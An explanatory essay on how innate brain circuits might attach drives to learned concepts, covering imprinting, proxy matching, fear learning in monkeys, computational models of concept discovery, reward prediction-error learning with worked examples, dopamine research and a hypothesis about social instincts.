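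Pope went further and inferred from the size of the genome that most of the brain must be learned. Turner thought this inference was invalid, because a short program can produce a very long output. One tiny theoretical computer with only five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. A genome can also rely on the environment. If parents always showed their children pictures of bears, every child would acquire the concept of a bear without any gene describing one. (Even the comparison with a program is controversial: Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) maintains that the genome is neither a blueprint nor an algorithm.)

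Even an unlimited genome could not specify which neurons will represent Rita, because that depends on events after conception. This, rather than the genome's size, is the obstacle Turner has in mind. Wiring one drive to one concept would take very little information if the concept's location were fixed in advance.

Genes might instead store a description of the concept. One reader of Turner's essay imagined a genome that encoded a few rough images of trees and, once the brain had matured, connected a drive to whichever neuron responded most strongly to them. The reader did not think this literally happens, but argued that genes could identify death in a similar way, as the thing that follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner replied that genes would have just as much trouble locating most of those concepts. Cannell's proxy matching relies instead on cues that the senses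 can detect. Turner accepts that this works for imprinting, but could not think of a cue that would reliably pick out the thought "someone is cheating me".

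## How can a crude innate detector pick out a learned concept?

Cannell's first example of proxy matching was filial imprinting, by which a gosling learns to follow its mother. Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, define imprinting as learning a preference for something by perceiving it during a critical period, with little external reward. Thomas More described it as early as 1516, in artificially incubated chickens.

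Byrnes uses the same example to show how genes could attach a drive to something that they cannot describe.

### Imprinting step by step

Byrnes's version in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* needs two circuits. An innate detector in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus, responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother goose, even a boot. A learned predictor receives visual signals and sends its output to the Steering Subsystem, but this output carries no useful information when the gosling hatches.

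Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the detector trains the predictor. Each time the detector fires, it sends a ground-truth signal, and the predictor's connections change so that whatever the gosling is looking at will produce a stronger output next time. The gosling is nearly always looking at its mother, so the predictor learns her specific appearance, which the detector cannot register. These changes stop permanently when the critical period ends. The predictor then fires in proportion to how closely the scene matches what it learned. Innate circuitry can use this output to reward the gosling for staying near its mother, looking at her, and planning to get near her.

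This avoids the obstacle in Turner's argument because genes only have to specify where the predictor's output goes, while learning finds the right inputs.

In Cannell's version, an innate circuit detects something like a large moving object that stays nearby, while the learning part of the brain forms its own circuit for recognising the mother. The two circuits tend to be active at the same times, so the innate one can find the learned one and connect to it. The learned circuit then gradually takes over. The innate circuit can be much simpler than the learned one because it only has to distinguish the learned circuit from the other candidates at one stage of development.

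### Where Byrnes and Cannell differ

Cannell describes the learned concept as replacing the innate detector. Byrnes keeps the detector and adds a predictor between the concept and the drive. Byrnes suggests that in mammals this predictor is in the amygdala, where it learns which signals from the visual cortex accompany the detector's firing. Cannell accepted most of this but asked why the amygdala could not also contain the crude detector. Byrnes replied that visual signals pass through at least one stage of random mixing before they reach the amygdala. A learning circuit can still use the mixed signals because it learns what each input means from experience, but an innate detector needs inputs whose meaning is fixed in advance.

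Cannell also pointed out that a crude detector is a poor source of training labels. If an unreliable detector labels a set of photographs, 20% of which show cats, a program trained on those labels to recognise cats may simply learn the detector's mistakes. Cannell suspects that the brain avoids this by also using its general knowledge of what things look like. The learned recogniser would then accept only images that closely resemble those from the critical period. It could reject a dog or a stuffed animal that the detector would have misclassified as a cat, even if it had never encountered one before.

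It is less clear what happens after the critical period. One of Byrnes's readers objected that a predictor frozen so early could not learn the mother's smell or voice, and would become less accurate as the gosling's other concepts changed. Byrnes considered a rule by which the predictor would learn from any sighting it rated 95% likely to be the mother, treating it as certain. This might keep the predictor responding to the mother, or it might drift until it responded to meaningless patterns. He also thought the mechanism might switch off in adolescence, when a preference for familiar geese could replace it.

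Another reader recalled early experiments by Eckhard Hess in which young birds imprinted more strongly on an object the more they ran after it. If that is right, the bird's own effort affects what it learns, which neither version includes. Byrnes finds his account of imprinting plausible but says he has not read the research deeply enough to know whether it is correct.

### Newborn babies and faces

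Human babies may have a crude detector for faces. Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that newborns follow a moving face-like pattern further than a scrambled one. According to *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults*, babies also prefer face-like arrangements of dots to the same arrangements upside down. Some researchers have reported a similar response in fetuses during the last three months of pregnancy, but others have questioned their methods. During infancy, babies come to prefer real faces to face-like patterns.

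This is what we would expect if an innate detector directed a baby's gaze while the cortex learned what faces look like. But the two changes could also happen independently, and researchers still disagree about whether the early preference is innate. The macaques that grew up without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches in their cortex, which suggests that a detector would not be enough by itself.

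### Lambs raised by goats

Experiments on sheep and goats show that such early learning can last into adulthood. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, had goats raise newborn lambs and sheep raise newborn kids. There were 21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998). As adults, the males preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species.

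A fuller report, *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), found that the males' preferences hardly changed when the animals then lived only with their own species for three years. The females' preference for the foster species had been weaker from the start, and within one to two years they would mate only with their own, though they kept some social interest in the other. The window thus seems to close in males but not in females, at least for choosing a mate. Castrating males within two days of birth slightly weakened their social preference, but when they later received testosterone, they had the same mating preference as intact males.

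The fostered animals played and groomed like their foster species, but they still climbed, browsed, fought and called like their own. Fostering also left their urge to mate intact, but changed which kind of animal aroused it.

According to Times Higher Education, the kids could mix freely with other goats while growing up, so seeing their own species was not enough to fix the preference. This is a problem for the simplest version of proxy matching, because a detector for large, nearby, moving animals would have responded to the other goats too. Something must have given the mother more influence. It may have been feeding, grooming or the time she spent close by, but the experiments do not show which.

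Other species learn such preferences to different degrees. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* describes similar fostering experiments with cotton mice and white-footed mice, in which each mouse could move between two potential mates in separate chambers. The mice's preference for their own species was largely learned, but more so in one species than in the other. Chamberlain and colleagues warn that researchers have studied the forms of imprinting with such different methods that it is hard to tell whether these forms share a mechanism. A goat's choice of mate is therefore only indirect evidence about how a gosling learns to follow its mother.

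### Monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers

An innate detector can also influence learning without triggering a reaction itself. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989), Cook and Mineka report experiments with laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen a snake. At first these monkeys were not afraid of toy snakes and readily reached over one to get food.

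Cook and Mineka filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the films so that the same terror appeared to be a response to either smaller toy snakes or artificial flowers. Twenty-two other monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Afterwards, those shown the snake films took much longer to reach over a toy snake and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Those shown the flower films reached over flowers as quickly as before.

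In a second experiment, 20 monkeys each saw a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit on film. In one version the filmed monkeys feared the crocodile, and in the other they feared the rabbit. Only the crocodile version produced any fear. Monkeys that saw the rabbit version did not become afraid of either toy, so they had to see a monkey react to the crocodile, not just see a crocodile and a frightened monkey in the same film. In an earlier experiment, monkeys learned about equally fast whether filmed flowers or filmed snakes signalled food, so flowers were not just harder to learn about.

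Two innate reactions seem to work together here. The sight of a terrified monkey upsets a monkey watching it, which provides a ground-truth signal for fear. Some further bias makes this fear attach easily to a snake and hardly at all to a flower, which limits what the watching monkey learns to fear.

Nobody has established which features the innate snake detector responds to. Cook and Mineka doubted explanations that depend on a snake moving by itself, being slimy or smelling of reptile, because the toys did none of these things. They also did not think they had shown that monkeys inherit a complete image of a snake. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, later proposed an evolved "fear module" centred on the amygdala that reacts automatically to ancestral dangers and is largely beyond conscious control. If Byrnes is right about the random mixing of visual signals,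 the amygdala could hold the learned part of this module, but the innate snake detector would have to be somewhere else.

The evidence from people is weaker. In some experiments, people who received electric shocks while looking at pictures of snakes or spiders kept reacting to the pictures for longer than people shocked while looking at flowers or mushrooms. Other researchers failed to repeat the result, and adults have already heard a lot about snakes, so the difference could be learned.

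### From moving objects to hands and gaze

Researchers can use computer models to test whether a crude cue contains enough information to find a concept. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) tested this with hands in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*. Babies soon learn to recognise hands, even though hands are small, change shape constantly and do not stand out in a scene. The general-purpose learning programs of the time did not discover hands from videos.

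Ullman and colleagues gave their program one built-in bias, a detector for "mover" events. It divides the image into small squares and detects motion that enters a square, stays briefly and leaves, after which the square looks different. This is roughly what happens when a hand picks up a cup. The detector has no information about hands or objects.

The researchers used about 65 minutes of video of people moving around and handling things. About 65% of the image regions the detector selected contained hands. They also tried three other cues, including how eye-catching a region was and how likely it was to contain an object. Fewer than 2% of the regions each cue selected contained hands.

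At first, a recogniser trained on the mover events was right 97% of the time when it identified something as a hand, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly those grasping objects. The program improved by following each hand for up to two seconds, which showed it the same hand in other positions, and by learning where hands tend to be in relation to the face and arms. It could then recognise a hand by its place on the body even if it looked unfamiliar, or by its appearance if it was somewhere unexpected. After three rounds the program did almost as well as one that had learned from labels supplied by people.

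The program also used the same cue to learn to judge where people were looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so each mover event supplied a picture of a face and a probable direction of gaze. After learning from videos of seven people, the program judged the gaze of an eighth with accuracy close to that of adult observers.

Besides the mover detector, the program needed a ready-made face detector and a built-in tendency to associate hands with faces. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether babies are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them early. But their model shows how one crude cue can lead to a concept and then to a second, less obvious one. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports a similar benefit from learning in stages. It compares pairs of similar networks that learned to predict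 events in moving scenes, and the network that had first learned a simpler concept, such as whether something is alive, had the advantage.

Ullman and colleagues predict that a baby who often watched a mechanical device move objects would begin to treat it like a hand. This would be the same kind of misfire as a gosling following a boot.

### Finding letters without labels

All these examples depend on a cue in what the animal or program sees. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2025) asked whether a system could identify concepts only from how they relate to one another, without built-in information about what they look like.

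Their program receives a long series of images, each standing for one letter of ordinary English text from Wikipedia. The images are handwritten letters in one version and small photographs in the other, with apples standing for "a", aquarium fish for "b" and so on. The researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, so the program could not use knowledge of shapes. They also gave the program no information about which letter each image stood for, or whether two images stood for the same letter.

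The program's only built-in knowledge of the letters is a fixed table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, "h" follows "t" about 14% of the time. The rest of the program is an encoder, a small neural network that starts with random connections and learns to assign each image a probability of being each of the 26 letters.

Training uses pairs of neighbouring images. The encoder estimates e(x), the probability that the first image shows the letter x, and the table converts these probabilities into a forecast of the second letter. The forecast for y is the sum of e(x) × P(y|x) over all 26 letters x, where P(y|x) is the frequency with which y follows x. The encoder also estimates letter probabilities directly from the second image. The loss, or measure of error, is the average negative logarithm of the probability of picking out the right second image from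 the forecast alone. It is low when the forecast fits the encoder's estimate for that image better than its estimates for all the other images. Training gradually adjusts the encoder's connections to reduce this loss.

Pair frequencies help distinguish letters that are about equally common. In the Wikipedia text, "l" and "h" each have a frequency of about 3.67%, but "h" follows "t" far more often than "l" does.

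Pickett and colleagues then added an innate response to the sequence "fnord", a word that characters in a series of novels are born to fear. A fixed circuit combined the encoder's guesses for five images in a row and responded if the images were likely enough to spell the word. The table shows how often the system was right on images it had not seen during training.

| Task | Handwritten letters | Photographs | Chance |
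|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting "fnord" | 99.9% | 85.5% | 50% |
| Detecting 2,000 other sequences (average) | 99.1% | 83.7% | 50% |
| Identifying a single image | 82.1% | 23.8% | 3.85% |
| Identifying a single image after training with labels | 82.3% | 33.4% | 3.85% |

For handwriting, the program did practically as well as the same network trained with labels. It was much worse at identifying single photographs, but it could usually detect the word by combining five uncertain guesses. Programs that knew only the frequencies of single letters detected "fnord" in handwriting no more than 69% of the time.

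*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) had already described how a learner could match images to words by their relations, without ever seeing them together. The learner finds the pairing in which things that are similar in one set are also similar in the other. Pickett and colleagues add an innate reaction to a concept whose appearance nobody specified in advance. They mention the human drive for social acceptance as a possible example.

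The method depends on some strong assumptions. The relations in the table must still hold in the world where the system learns. The system must also be told in advance that there are 26 categories and roughly how often the trigger word will appear, which it uses to set its confidence threshold for responding. Most importantly, a single attempt usually failed because the encoder got stuck on a wrong assignment of images to letters. The researchers therefore trained 64 encoders from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss. It is not obvious how a brain, which develops only once, could do the same.

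Size is another difficulty. A table for 26 letters has only 676 entries, but Pickett and colleagues calculate that one for 30,000 words would have nearly a billion. At one byte per entry, that is more than the whole human genome can hold. Genes could perhaps store the relations among a few important concepts, but nobody has shown that they do.

### What would be the proxy for cheating?

Turner does not count imprinting as an answer to his question about the thought "someone is cheating me", because imprinting starts from something the senses can detect. A proxy for that thought would have to accompany it reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Turner considered bodily signs of anger as the proxy and found this implausible. It also looks circular, since something must first make the person angry.

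Turner also objected that Cannell's examples did not seem to show that genes can reliably locate learned concepts. Cannell replied that the method is only reasonably reliable, and only when an animal grows up in a fairly normal environment.

Cannell's most detailed suggestion for a case like this concerns jealousy, which he groups with anger, vengeance and a sense of justice as forms of one drive to punish. He proposes a chain of proxies in which attraction first attaches to a particular person, much as in imprinting. Other innate circuits respond to visible or audible signs of attraction, such as gaze, smiles, touch and tone of voice. Together, the attachment and these circuits could pick out the concept "the person I desire is attracted to someone else". He also takes people's anger at inanimate objects as a sign that the drive to punish relies on crude cues.

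The gaze model shows that a chain of this sort can work, but only if each step has a cue to detect. Cheating has no typical appearance. A swindler may be charming, and the victim may discover the fraud months later from a bank statement. The closest cue might be the failure of an expected reward to arrive when someone else is involved, but this also happens when a friend is unlucky or makes an honest mistake. Distinguishing these cases from cheating requires knowing what the other person intended, which is already part of the concept the cue was supposed to find.

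## How does a learned predictor turn a momentary reward into a lasting goal?

Imprinting keeps a gosling close to a mother it can see, but people also pursue things that are far away and that they have experienced only once. Byrnes gives the example of eating a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. He loved it, and although the taste lasted only a few minutes, two years later he still wanted another slice enough to drop hints to his family before his birthday.

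### One slice of cake

Before the first bite, Byrnes's world-model already contained cakes, forks and bakeries, so he could form the thought "I am eating prinsesstårta". If asked, he would have said the cake would be very good, but his body did not prepare for anything special.

Then he took a bite. Innate circuits in his brainstem reacted to the taste by making him salivate, releasing hormones and changing his heart rate. His learned predictors had forecast only a mild version of these reactions, so the innate circuits sent signals that corrected the predictors. After the correction, the pattern of brain activity for "I am eating prinsesstårta" produced a stronger forecast of salivation, hormones and, most importantly, positive valence.

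From then on, any thought that activates this pattern gains some valence. Idly remembering the cake activates it a little, vaguely thinking of getting another one activates it more, and deciding to phone the bakery activates it more still. Higher-valence thoughts tend to displace lower-valence ones, so Byrnes's mind tends to move from the memory toward the plan. On this account, having the goal largely means having this tendency. Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of the planning stage and relies on intuition for it.

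The innate circuits can still interfere with the plan. If Byrnes feels sick when he picks up the phone, a predictor signals that the call will probably lead to eating, and innate circuitry lowers the valence of calling. He knows he will be well by the time the cake arrives next week, but ordering it still feels slightly disgusting. He may order it anyway, perhaps because he likes to think of himself as someone who plans ahead. Byrnes thinks the predictors of specific reactions, such as salivation, matter mostly in the last few seconds before eating. He believes longer plans depend mostly on valence, partly because of an experiment on salt-deprived rats.

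### The arithmetic of learning from errors

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for this kind of correction. In its simplest form it is:

new V = V + α(r − V)

V is the reward the learner predicts, r is the reward it receives, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The difference r − V is the prediction error. As *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains, a positive error raises the value of the cue that came before the reward, and a negative error lowers it.

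Suppose a slice of cake is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and you predict nothing the first time you raise the fork. The first error is 10, so your prediction rises by half of that, to 5. The next three slices produce errors of 5, 2.5 and 1.25, which raise your prediction to 7.5, 8.75 and 9.38. If the fifth slice is stale and worth only 2, the error is −7.38 and your prediction falls to 5.69.

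When several cues appear together, their predictions add up. This explains an odd result called blocking, described in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997). A rat first learns that a light predicts food. Researchers then present the light and a sound together, followed by food. The rat still expects food after the light, but not after the sound alone. The light already predicted the food, so there was no prediction error to make the rat learn about the sound.

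The rule covers rewards that arrive at once, but a phone call to a bakery produces no reward for days. Temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science, extends the rule to delayed rewards. It defines the value of a moment t as the total reward that the learner can expect from then on:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, E means the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A learner would have to wait for all the rewards before it could check such a prediction. But the definition also implies that V(t) = E[r(t) + γV(t+1)], so the learner can check each prediction against the next one. The error is:

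δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

In this formula V stands for the learner's current estimates. After each step, the learner adds αδ(t) to its estimate for time t.

To get cake, you phone the bakery, go to the counter, and raise a forkful to your mouth. Only the last step brings a reward, again worth 10. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The values of all three steps start at zero, and the table shows them after each order.

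| Order | Phone call | Bakery counter | Raised fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |

During the second order, the error at the counter is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the counter's value rises by half of this, to 2.25. The phone call gains no value until the third order, because the counter's value is still 0 when the second call is made. After many orders, the three values approach 8.1, 9 and 10.

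Byrnes wanted another cake after eating a single slice. Through his world-model, the thought of phoning the bakery activates the concept of eating the cake, which already has value from the first bite, so he can be drawn to a plan he has never carried out. Without a world-model, temporal-difference learning would need several cake orders to give the call any value. Schultz and colleagues applied temporal-difference learning to rewards a few seconds away and did not know how far into the future such predictions could reach.

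### A spider you cannot see

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that some predictors must both influence which plan a person chooses and send their output back to the innate circuits. He uses a spider to explain why.

Suppose an innate detector in your brainstem produces a negative reward when you see a large spider. If you then shut your eyes, the spider is just as dangerous, but the detector has nothing to respond to. Genes cannot build a detector for "there is a spider near me that I can't see".

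Ordinary generalisation of learned value would help only for a while. Seeing a spider and knowing that one is nearby involve many of the same concepts, so some of the bad value would carry over from the first to the second. If the carried-over value starts at −8 and the learning rate is 0.5, it shrinks to −4, then −2, then −1, because no negative reward arrives while your eyes are shut. You would soon learn to deal with spiders by shutting your eyes.

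Byrnes suggests that people avoid this because the brain also generalises before it produces the reward. While you look at the spider, the detector trains a predictor on the concepts that are active, including "spider nearby", which stays active when you shut your eyes. The predictor therefore keeps signalling to the innate circuits, which respond with real fear and a real negative reward. If that reward is −6, the value of the situation settles at −6 instead of fading to zero. Byrnes calls this generalisation "upstream" of the reward signal and the ordinary kind "downstream". Upstream generalisation would also let Rita's remark start to sting an hour later, when you work out what she meant.

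But if the detector stops responding when you shut your eyes, the predictor should unlearn its forecast too. Byrnes proposes that the innate circuit works in two modes. When it has clear evidence of its own, it overrides the predictor and corrects it. Otherwise it adopts the predictor's output, so there is no error to correct and the forecast sustains itself. This explanation is incomplete, because fears usually fade when people repeatedly meet the thing they fear without harm. The innate circuits must sometimes override the predictor with a signal that there is no threat, and it is not obvious how they could distinguish a safe basement from one where the spider is out of sight.

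### Dopamine as the error signal

The best-known evidence that brains compute prediction errors comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Schultz and colleagues describe recordings from single neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of these neurons fired briefly just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

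These responses match the sign of δ, which is positive for unexpected juice, zero for expected juice and negative for missing juice. The cells did not respond this way to unpleasant events, such as a puff of air on the hand.

Dopamine also seems to strengthen the connections that were active just before it arrived. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews evidence that this happens in the striatum when an unexpected reward releases dopamine. In the cake example, the neurons that represent the raised fork would gain influence, while those that represent yesterday's lunch would not.

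Byrnes places the predictors of threat mainly in the amygdala. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) lists the amygdala among the regions where some neurons signal errors in predicting reward. These neurons send their signal to selected groups of cells, rather than broadcasting it widely as dopamine neurons do, which is closer to what a system with many separate predictors would need. This suggests that the amygdala learns from errors, but it supports Byrnes's view only indirectly because the errors concern reward, not danger.

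### Challenges to the standard theory

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals learn in the opposite direction, from rewards back to cues. In their theory, an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for cues that preceded the reward more often than chance would explain. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* gives the calculation as the average strength of the animal's memory of a cue when a reward arrives, minus that memory's average strength at all times.

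The animal can then turn this backward-looking knowledge into a forecast. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* explains how, using Bayes' rule:

p(r|c) = p(c|r) × p(r) / p(c)

Here p(c|r) is the fraction of rewards that came after the cue, p(r|c) is the fraction of cues that are followed by the reward, and p(r) and p(c) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose you have eaten ten cakes, a bell rang before eight of them, and the bell has rung 20 times in all. The chance of cake after the bell is 0.8 × 10/20, or 0.4.

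Jeong and colleagues compared the two theories in eleven tests on mice. They measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, whereas the standard theory predicts that the first drops produce the largest response because they are the least expected. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth was not simply due to their discovering that they liked sugar.

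Other tests concern the backward transfer of value in the table above. When one cue leads to a second cue and then to a reward, the standard theory implies that, over training, dopamine should start responding to the second cue before it starts responding to the first. In the mice, the two responses grew together. Jeong and colleagues also suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. According to their simulation of the standard theory, this should have prevented learning, but every mouse still learned. However, Amo and colleagues had reported earlier in 2022 that dopamine responses do shift gradually backward in time, so the evidence on this point conflicts.

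Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a form of temporal-difference learning might still fit their results, because the theory's predictions depend on how the brain divides a delay into separate moments, and theorists are largely free to choose how to model this. Qian and colleagues later found that extra rewards weakened a learned cue more when they came without warning than when another cue announced them. They took this as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls this conclusion premature. If the animals treated the two cues as alike, every announced reward would have confirmed that such cues come before rewards, which would have protected the original cue.

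*Duration between rewards* describes experiments in which the amount learned from each reward increased in proportion to the time between rewards. The fixed learning rate of 0.5 in the cake example is therefore a simplification, whichever theory is right.

Dopamine may also signal prediction errors unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. If so, dopamine may help the brain both build its model of the world and assign value to the things in it.

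*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in predicting actions. Mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine behaved much as the standard theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, it responded to the mouse's movement and hardly at all to reward. This response shrank as the mice got used to making a particular movement after a particular sound, and grew when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound.

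Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice made the mouse more likely to repeat that choice on later trials. A computer model could not learn the task from errors in predicting actions alone, because it just repeated its random choices. It learned fastest when it also used errors in predicting reward. The model learned which action to take from the reward errors, and the action errors then turned that action into a habit.

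Greenstreet and colleagues also found responses to threats in the tail of the striatum. Other laboratories had already proposed that dopamine there signals errors in predicting threat, so the amygdala may not be the only place where the brain learns what to fear.

### What survives if the standard theory is wrong?

Byrnes's account of the cake requires an innate reaction to the taste, a process that links this reaction to the right concept, and a way for that link to give valence to later thoughts. None of this requires dopamine to signal δ. A brain that searched its memory for the cause of a delicious taste would also identify the cake, and the innate reaction would still determine which events were worth explaining.

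If Jeong and colleagues are right, the main idea we would have to give up is the step-by-step transfer of value shown in the table. A person might instead connect the phone call directly with the cake because the call reliably came first. If anything, that would make planning easier to explain.

The spider argument is more vulnerable, because it assumes that learned value fades when no reward or punishment follows. Jeong and colleagues' theory implies that animals remember what came before a reward even after the rewards stop, and in their mice the cue continued to trigger dopamine release for some time after that. But the mice stopped licking in anticipation. A fear that depended on learned value alone would probably also stop influencing behaviour, so there is still a reason for predictors to feed the innate circuits.

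Greenstreet and colleagues' results suggest that some lasting behaviour is habit rather than the pursuit of a goal. The researchers cite work in which associations between sights and actions, stored in the tail of the caudate (the primate counterpart of the tail of the mouse striatum), lasted more than 100 days without reward. Someone who walks to the bakery every Saturday may want cake or may just be repeating what they did last Saturday. Byrnes's wish for prinsesstårta is hard to explain as a habit, because he had eaten it once and was making new plans to get it. The dopamine experiments do not test such wishes directly, since the animals waited only seconds for their rewards.

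### Why the spider and not the exercise bike?

A learner also has to work out which of the many things around it deserves the credit or the blame. In Schultz and colleagues' full model, the prediction is a weighted sum of many inputs:

V(t) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the activity of input i at time t, and wᵢ is its weight. After each trial, the weight changes by α Σ xᵢ(t)δ(t), where the sum covers every moment of the trial. An error therefore changes the weight of every input that is active when it arrives, and no others. Schultz and colleagues recognised this as a weakness, because the error is a single number that does not identify its cause. They warned that an animal relying on the error alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They thought that attention must help, but they left it out of their model.

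Attention is central to Byrnes's answer. When a spider appears, the innate detector turns your eyes and head toward it and briefly forces you to think about it. The correction reaches the predictor at about the same time. In the model, suppose attention raises the activity of "spider" to 1 while "basement" stays at 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, an error of −10 changes the weight of "spider" by −5 and that of "basement" by only −0.5. Innate circuits may also control when a predictor learns, and Byrnes thinks they turn off learning in some predictors while a person is attending to someone else.

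A critic replied with a harder case, in which you are alone in a dark basement and a spider lands on an old exercise bike. You would naturally look at the bike as well as the spider, but you would hardly expect to become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes agreed that you would look at the bike and learn something about it. In his view, the bike, the basement and the dim light each become weak evidence of danger. If you return to the same bike in the same basement, the evidence adds up and you may feel uneasy. A different bike in a bright gym is too weak a sign of danger to make you noticeably uneasy, and further harmless bikes soon cancel what remains of the association. But if spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places, you would start to feel nervous when you saw a bike.

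Blocking may also help. If you are already afraid of spiders, the spider predicts most of your fright, so little prediction error is left to make you fear the bike.

Past experience also affects how much attention a cue receives. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes two theories of this effect. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that attention increases to cues that have been reliable predictors, while John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed that it increases to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. The theories differ on cues that have always predicted the same thing, but both imply that you would learn slowly about a familiar exercise bike, because it has never predicted anything important and its consequences aren't uncertain.

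Attention cannot be the whole explanation. Cook and Mineka's monkeys, which learned from films to fear toy snakes but not flowers, seem to have had an innate bias as well. Attention also needs something to guide it. An innate circuit can turn your eyes toward a spider because the spider has a location, but the contempt in Rita's remark has none. Unless something directs your attention to her opinion of you when the remark hurts, you might just as easily learn to dislike the soup.

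## How could a drive reach friendship, approval or status?

Innate circuits can't directly detect what Rita thinks of you. Byrnes published a hypothesis about how they might do so indirectly in November 2024, and rewrote important parts of it in the third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026). His main idea is that innate circuits can detect your own feelings, and that the brain can reuse what it learns about those feelings to detect how someone else feels.

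### From your own feelings to someone else's

The hypothesis starts with innate circuits that detect other members of the same species by sight, sound, touch or smell. Byrnes argues that nearly all animals must have such circuits, because they have innate ways of mating, fighting, huddling or caring for their young. The circuits can be crude. The one for human faces may respond to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. When a circuit detects someone, it triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which briefly turns your eyes and thoughts toward that person. Just thinking of someone can also trigger the reflex, through a learned predictor.

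The hypothesis also needs predictors that the brain trains on your own feelings. When you stub your toe, innate circuits register the pain directly, and your learned concept of pain is active at the same time. Byrnes proposes that the innate signal trains a predictor to respond to this concept. Other predictors do the same for pleasure, stress and so on. This resembles proxy matching, except that the cue is a feeling in the body instead of a moving shape.

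However, the feeling and the concept do not always occur together. When you read a novel whose hero is in a rage, your concept of rage is active, but your body may be calm or only mildly irritated. A predictor that learned from such moments would learn the wrong association. Byrnes therefore proposes that innate circuitry turns off learning in these predictors unless you are paying attention to your own body. The predictors still produce output while learning is off.

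Suppose your friend Zoe walks in with her jaw clenched. The social attention reflex turns your attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body. Your concepts of bodily feelings usually have to match the signals from your body, but for that moment they can respond to whatever you associate with Zoe. You know, perhaps partly from your own experience, that a clenched jaw goes with stress, so seeing hers activates your concept of stress, and the predictor responds as if you were stressed yourself. But because the reflex has just fired, innate circuits can treat the predictor's output as information about Zoe.

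Byrnes thinks this is only a brief association between the thought of Zoe and a feeling, and doesn't require you to see things from her point of view. It works only for feelings, because the hypothalamus has signals for pain, arousal and goosebumps but none for saxophones, so it can't respond when you realise that Zoe is looking at one. Byrnes infers that social instincts can respond directly to what other people seem to feel, but not to what they see or think.

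One of Byrnes's readers doubted that the thought "she is happy" has enough in common with being happy. If it did, the reader added, people could cheer themselves up all day by telling themselves that others were happy. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share the concept of juggling, and that happiness works the same way. He also pointed out that someone who knows Sally is miserable cannot simply decide to believe she is happy, although people do sometimes talk themselves into such beliefs.

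### Why learning has to stop

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that basic empathy needs no special mechanism because the brain represents your own happiness and another person's in similar ways. A predictor that has learned to value one should therefore also respond to the other. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that this effect would not last. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta on first seeing it, but one bite corrects the mistake. Similarly, your friend Ahmed's dinner does not fill your stomach, and a punch that hits him does not hurt you, so your predictors should learn not to respond to either.

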